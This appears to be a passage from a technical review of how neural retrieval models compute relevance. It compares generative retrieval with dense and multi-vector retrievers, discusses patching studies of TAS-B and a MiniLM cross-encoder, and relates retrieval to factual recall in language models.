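Atomic models and dense retrievers both rank documents by dot product, so parts of the three-stage mechanism may also occur in other search models or in language models that recall facts.

### Atomic models as dense retrievers

Nguyen and Yates (2023), in *Generative Retrieval as Dense Retrieval*, write an atomic model's score for document d and query q in a form equivalent to

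score(d, q) = w_d · h(q)

Here h(q) is the decoder's final state and w_d is the document's row in the unembedding matrix. A dense retriever uses the same formula, but its w_d comes from an encoder that reads the document's text. Nguyen and Yates conclude that an atomic model is no more expressive than a dense retriever. The T5 encoder and the decoder layers together correspond to a dense retriever's query encoder. The three stages therefore describe how the model computes h(q), and a late MLP promotes a document by moving h(q) towards that document's row.

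The formula limits what the model can do, however its layers work. In T5-large, h(q) and w_d have 1,024 entries each, so a table of every document's score for every query has a rank of at most 1,024. This hardly restricts searches with one right answer. Even with only two entries per vector, any number of document vectors of equal length can point in different directions around a circle, and each document ranks first for a query vector that points in the same direction. But two documents can take the top two places only if their vectors are neighbours on the circle.

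The two kinds of model differ mainly in how they obtain the document vectors. An atomic model starts with random rows and adjusts them during training, so it has no meaningful row for a document it has not seen, although IncDSI can fit one afterwards. To test whether this matters, Nguyen and Yates built Tied-Atomic, which computes each row by passing the document's text through T5. They also trained it as dense retrievers usually are, by contrasting the right document with a selection of wrong ones.

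On NQ320K, Tied-Atomic ranked the right document first for 65.3% of queries, compared with 60.0% for an ordinary atomic model of the same size. On the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO, a small Tied-Atomic model reached an MRR@10 of 33.4%, compared with 24.2% for a larger atomic model. Nguyen and Yates changed the training as well as the rows, and on MS MARCO they also trained on a cross-encoder's scores, so these results do not show how much the rows alone contributed.

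Their ordinary dense retriever scored 64.5% on NQ320K, far above the 24.5% published for the dense retriever ANCE. The two scores may come from different versions of the collection, but weak dense baselines probably explain some of generative models' apparent lead on this benchmark.

### Multi-token models as multi-vector retrievers

A multi-vector dense retriever stores one vector for every token of a document instead of one for the whole document. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Retrieval as Multi-Vector Dense Retrieval*, argue that generative models compute relevance in the same form:

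rel(d, q) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Here dᵢ is the vector for document token i, and eⱼ is the vector for query token j. The alignment matrix A determines how much each pair counts. In ColBERT, a widely used multi-vector retriever, Aᵢⱼ is 1 if document token i is the best match for query token j, and 0 otherwise.

Their derivation reduces the decoder to one cross-attention step. When the model predicts identifier token i, this step returns

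hᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W_V eⱼ

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight on query token j. The logit of the correct identifier token is the dot product of hᵢ with that token's row wᵢ:

wᵢ · hᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ (W_Vᵀ wᵢ) · eⱼ

Adding up the logits of all the identifier's tokens gives

rel(d, q) = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ (W_Vᵀ wᵢ) · eⱼ

This matches the multi-vector formula, with W_Vᵀ wᵢ as the document vector and the attention weights as the alignment matrix.

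For an atomic identifier there is only one i, and attention always starts from the same start token, so the weights depend only on the query. The formula then becomes

rel(d, q) = (W_Vᵀ w) · (Σⱼ αⱼ eⱼ)

This is one document vector times one query vector, as in ordinary dense retrieval. The result therefore adds something new only for multi-token identifiers.

In their derivation, Wu and colleagues ignore the nonlinear activation functions, fold the remaining MLP weights into W_V, and leave out the interaction between layers. They include only the cross-attention output from the residual stream in hᵢ. The derivation covers training, where the model always receives the correct earlier tokens, and they did not examine whether it extends to generating an identifier token by token.

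They also use logits in place of log probabilities. They justify this in the paper's appendix by pointing out that early in training the correct token contributes almost nothing to the softmax's denominator. But the denominators can still differ between documents. Suppose documents A and B have first tokens with equal logits and a probability of 0.5 each. A's second token has a logit of 3 and the only alternative has a logit of 4, so its probability is 0.27. B's second token has a logit of 2 and the only alternative has a logit of 0, so its probability is 0.88. A has the higher sum of logits, but the model gives A a probability of 0.13 and B 0.44, so it ranks B first.

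ColBERT finds the best document token for each query token, while in the formula for generative retrieval, each document token distributes its attention over the query tokens. An invented example shows why the direction of alignment matters. Suppose the query contains the words "author" and "Potter". The document word "Rowling" scores 3 with "author" and 1 with "Potter", and the document word "Potter" scores 1 with "author" and 4 with "Potter". For simplicity, each word counts only its best match.

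| Document | Best document word for each query word | Best query word for each document word |
|---|---|---|
| "Rowling", "Potter" | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| "Potter", "Potter" | 1 + 4 = 5 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

ColBERT's direction gives the second document a lower score because nothing in it matches "author" well. The other direction doesn't measure whether the document covers every query word, so it gives the second document a higher score.

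Wu and colleagues trained T5 versions of ColBERT and of SEAL, a generative model whose identifiers are short passages from the document. To exclude the effects of the search procedure, they had each model rank the correct document and BM25's top 100. They also tested ColBERT with its alignment reversed. The table shows how often each model ranked the correct document first.

| Model | NQ320K (%) | MS MARCO sample (%) |
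|---|---|---|
| ColBERT, best document token for each query token | 61.3 | 46.5 |
| ColBERT with alignment reversed | 53.2 | 34.8 |
| SEAL | 47.4 | 35.3 |

Reversing the alignment produces 58% of the gap between ColBERT and SEAL on NQ320K and the whole gap on MS MARCO. This is fairly good evidence that the direction matters, but it does not test the derivation. Researchers could test it by calculating rel(d, q) from a trained decoder's weights and comparing the result with the model's logits.

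Wu and colleagues also found that SEAL's attention favours query words identical to the document word, and that this preference is stronger for rare words. This result may not apply to models that use numerical codes as identifiers, because those codes cannot be identical to a query word, whereas SEAL's identifiers are ordinary text.

Another of their results makes generative retrieval look less like multi-vector retrieval. They prove a bound on how far the attention weights can be from a matrix with identical rows, and on MS MARCO they measured a relatively small difference. If the rows were exactly identical, all of a document's tokens would weight the query in the same way. If different documents also shared those weights, the whole score would collapse into a single dot product:

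rel(d, q) = (Σᵢ W_Vᵀ wᵢ) · (Σⱼ αⱼ eⱼ)

Measuring how much the weights vary between documents would show how close a trained model comes to this.

### Whether the derivation fits the three stages

Reusch and Belinkov claim that query and document information interact only in the last stage of the decoder. The derivation cannot test this claim because it has only one cross-attention step and omits the late MLPs, on which atomic models depend most. It may still describe how the query affects the ranking when researchers fix those MLPs at their average output, since cross-attention and the unembedding matrix then probably match the query to documents.

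The claim about late interaction cannot hold in the same form for multi-token identifiers. From the second step on, the decoder's input contains part of an identifier, so even the first cross-attention layer can combine information about the query with information about a group of documents. Zhang and colleagues' patching results are compatible with this, since averaging early cross-attention noticeably lowered the accuracy of later tokens but not of the first.

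### Words in the vectors of dense retrievers

The cross-attention heads of atomic models write vectors that resemble words related to the query. Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022) found something similar in the dense retriever DPR, which starts from BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. In *What Are You Token About?*, they passed DPR's final query and passage vectors through BERT's original word-prediction layer, which DPR's training did not use or change.

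For the query "How many judges currently serve on the Supreme court?", the top words include "justices" and "nine". "Nine" is the answer, which DPR may have learned in pretraining or from similar training questions. Of the words that a question shares with its correct passage, 63% appear among the top 20 words for the question vector and 53% among those for the passage vector, up from 16% and 8% before retrieval training. Words that people are likely to ask about also rank higher for passage vectors. Words shared with the question had a mean reciprocal rank of 26.1%, compared with 3.0% for passage words in general.

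Ram and colleagues define query expansion more strictly than Reusch and Belinkov do. They count a word only if it is missing from the question but appears both in the correct passage and near the top of the question's list. Almost 14% of the top five words meet this definition. Applying the same definition to the cross-attention heads of an atomic model would help distinguish useful expansion from copying. For example, "town" and "village" would count for the query about *The Baytown Outlaws* only if the film's article contained them. Running the same heads in the original T5 would also show whether the expansion comes from retrieval training.

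The two findings concern different points in the computation. DPR ranks passages with the same vector that Ram and colleagues translated into words, while in an atomic model the heads' outputs mostly pass through more layers before the model ranks documents. Ram and colleagues also come close to testing whether DPR depends on such words. They found that DPR's vectors sometimes omit a word, such as "michael" in a passage about a person of that name. Adding information about the individual words back into the vectors improved retrieval. For example, it raised the dense retriever MPNet's score from 43.1% to 44.1% on a benchmark of varied search tasks.

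### Patching a dense retriever

In *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024) looked for components that respond to how often a query word occurs in a document. They used a retrieval axiom, a formal rule that a good ranking should follow. Under their axiom, if two documents are equally long, the one that contains a query word more often should score higher.

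They tested TAS-B, a dense retriever with six layers of 12 attention heads. For each query, they made two versions of a document by adding either a query word or the neutral word "a" to the end. They ran TAS-B on the version with "a", replaced one component's output with its output from the other version, and measured

effect = (patched score − score with "a") / (score with query word − score with "a")

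If the two versions score 10 and 12 and the patch raises the lower score to 11.5, the effect is 0.75. An effect of 1 means the component's output recovers the whole difference.

Chen and colleagues found four attention heads in early layers that detect repeated words and pass this information to later heads. Van Marken and Petcu repeated the work in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (2025) and found three such heads, in layers 0, 1 and 2. Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu also repeated it in *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (2025). They confirmed that the model encodes information about query words and extended the method to Spanish and Chinese.

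The heads probably do more than count words. When van Marken and Petcu put the added word at the start of the document instead of the end, patching the same three heads had a negative effect. TAS-B also encodes documents without access to the query, so the heads can detect only that a word repeats, not that it appears in the query.

Parry, Chen and colleagues (2025) released *MechIR*, a toolkit for running such experiments on dense retrievers and cross-encoders. In a preliminary comparison on a sample from two standard test collections, they found that no single head in a dense retriever responded strongly to an added query word, while several heads in a cross-encoder, mostly in the last layers, responded consistently. The dense retriever result seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' earlier finding of a few important heads. One possible reason is that the earlier study used only the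 100 queries, out of about 6,800, whose scores changed most when the documents were altered.

The same experiment would not work on a generative retrieval model, which receives no document text during a search. Its heads cannot count a document's words while it answers a query, so any effect of word frequency must already be in the weights. To test for such an effect, researchers would have to change the text before training, for example by adding a word to the first 32 tokens of some documents, and compare the resulting model with one trained on the original text.

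### How a cross-encoder computes relevance

A cross-encoder reads the query and the document together, so it can compare their words directly. *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025) traces this comparison in a 12-layer MiniLM model. The paper uses path patching, which changes what one component sends to another while holding the rest of the network fixed.

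They describe three groups of attention heads:

- Thirteen heads in layers 0 to 8 match query words with identical or similar words in the document.
- Two heads in layers 8 and 9 spread information about the rarer query words across the whole query.
- Four heads in layer 10 collect the results and pass them to the output.

Lu and colleagues propose that the last group computes something close to BM25, in which each query word contributes its number of matches times its inverse document frequency, a weight that is higher for rarer words. Two interventions support parts of this account. Replacing the 13 matching heads with their averages lowered the mean score for documents with an added query word from 5.1 to −4.4. They also found that the strongest single pattern in the model's word vectors correlates with word rarity (−0.71), and that changing a word's value in this pattern mostly raised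 or lowered the scores of documents containing the word as predicted.

They then tried to reproduce the cross-encoder's scores with a linear formula based on the 13 heads' attention weights and the rarity values. Across 12 datasets, the median correlation with the real scores was 0.84, compared with 0.46 for BM25. This is a good result for such a simple formula, and the multi-vector derivation lacks a test of this kind.

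The formula reproduces the rankings less well than the scores. Lu and colleagues report that it reaches 88% of the cross-encoder's ranking quality, measured by NDCG@10, which gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. But a formula with random inputs already scores 0.350 on average, compared with 0.451 for theirs and 0.510 for the cross-encoder. Measured from the random baseline, it recovers only

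(0.451 − 0.350) / (0.510 − 0.350) ≈ 63%

of the cross-encoder's advantage. BM25 itself scored 0.527, slightly better than the cross-encoder, so ranking quality on these datasets cannot show which of the two the formula resembles more.

In this cross-encoder, query and document information start to interact in layer 0, because both texts are in the input. Late interaction is therefore not a general property of neural search models. The contrast between attention heads that match words in MiniLM and MLPs that rank documents in T5-large is less certain, because Lu and colleagues left MiniLM's MLPs for future work, and these could also contribute to relevance.

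### Factual recall in language models

Language models also retrieve stored information when they complete a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2021) proposed that MLPs store such associations, with each neuron's input vector as a key and its output vector as the value. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) tried to find the layers that store particular facts and to change the facts there. Hase and colleagues later found that locating a fact hardly helps in choosing where to edit it.

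Factual recall in language models resembles retrieval in atomic models. In both, attention carries the subject, such as Harry Potter or the Space Needle, to the position where the model predicts the answer, and MLPs supply the stored association.

But in language models, the MLPs can also add facts about the building at the positions of the words "Space Needle", before attention carries anything to the end of the sentence. Yu and Ananiadou's experiments suggest that this early step matters, because their models mostly failed without the MLP neurons that feed later attention.

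In T5, the query's words have their own positions only in the encoder. If retrieval models worked in the same order as factual recall, the encoder's MLPs would add the document identifier and cross-attention would carry it to the decoder. The encoder swaps on NQ10k are evidence against this, although the encoder may still add ordinary knowledge about the query's subject.

The outputs also differ. A language model's output row for "Seattle" has to work in every context where the model uses the word, while the row for an atomic identifier only has to work for one document's queries.

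A generative retrieval model also has a closed, known set of possible answers. Researchers can rank every document for a query, or leave chosen documents out of the retrieval training and see what changes. With a large language model, they usually can't control which facts appeared in the training data. Retrieval models may therefore be useful for testing ideas about factual recall. However, a model could succeed on a closed set partly by learning to rule out the other documents, which it can't do in the same way for an open-ended question.

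Similar patterns are also weak evidence of a shared mechanism because the architecture forces some of them. Only cross-attention can bring the query into T5's decoder, so any decoder MLP that responds to the query must come after a cross-attention component. This order would appear even if the MLPs worked nothing like those in GPT. The ranking's heavy dependence on the last six MLPs is more informative because the architecture does not require it.

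The best evidence of a connection between factual recall and generative retrieval comes from the experiments with the original T5's outputs, which suggest that retrieval training reuses some of what T5 learned in pretraining. But this reuse seems weakest in the late MLPs, where a query is most likely to be associated with a document. A more direct test would use a T5 model that can answer factual questions and a retrieval model trained from it. Researchers could identify the late neurons that the first model needs to name the author of *Harry Potter*, then zero the same neurons in the retrieval model. If this harmed retrieval of the Harry Potter article much more than zeroing other equally active neurons did, the two tasks would share part of their mechanism.
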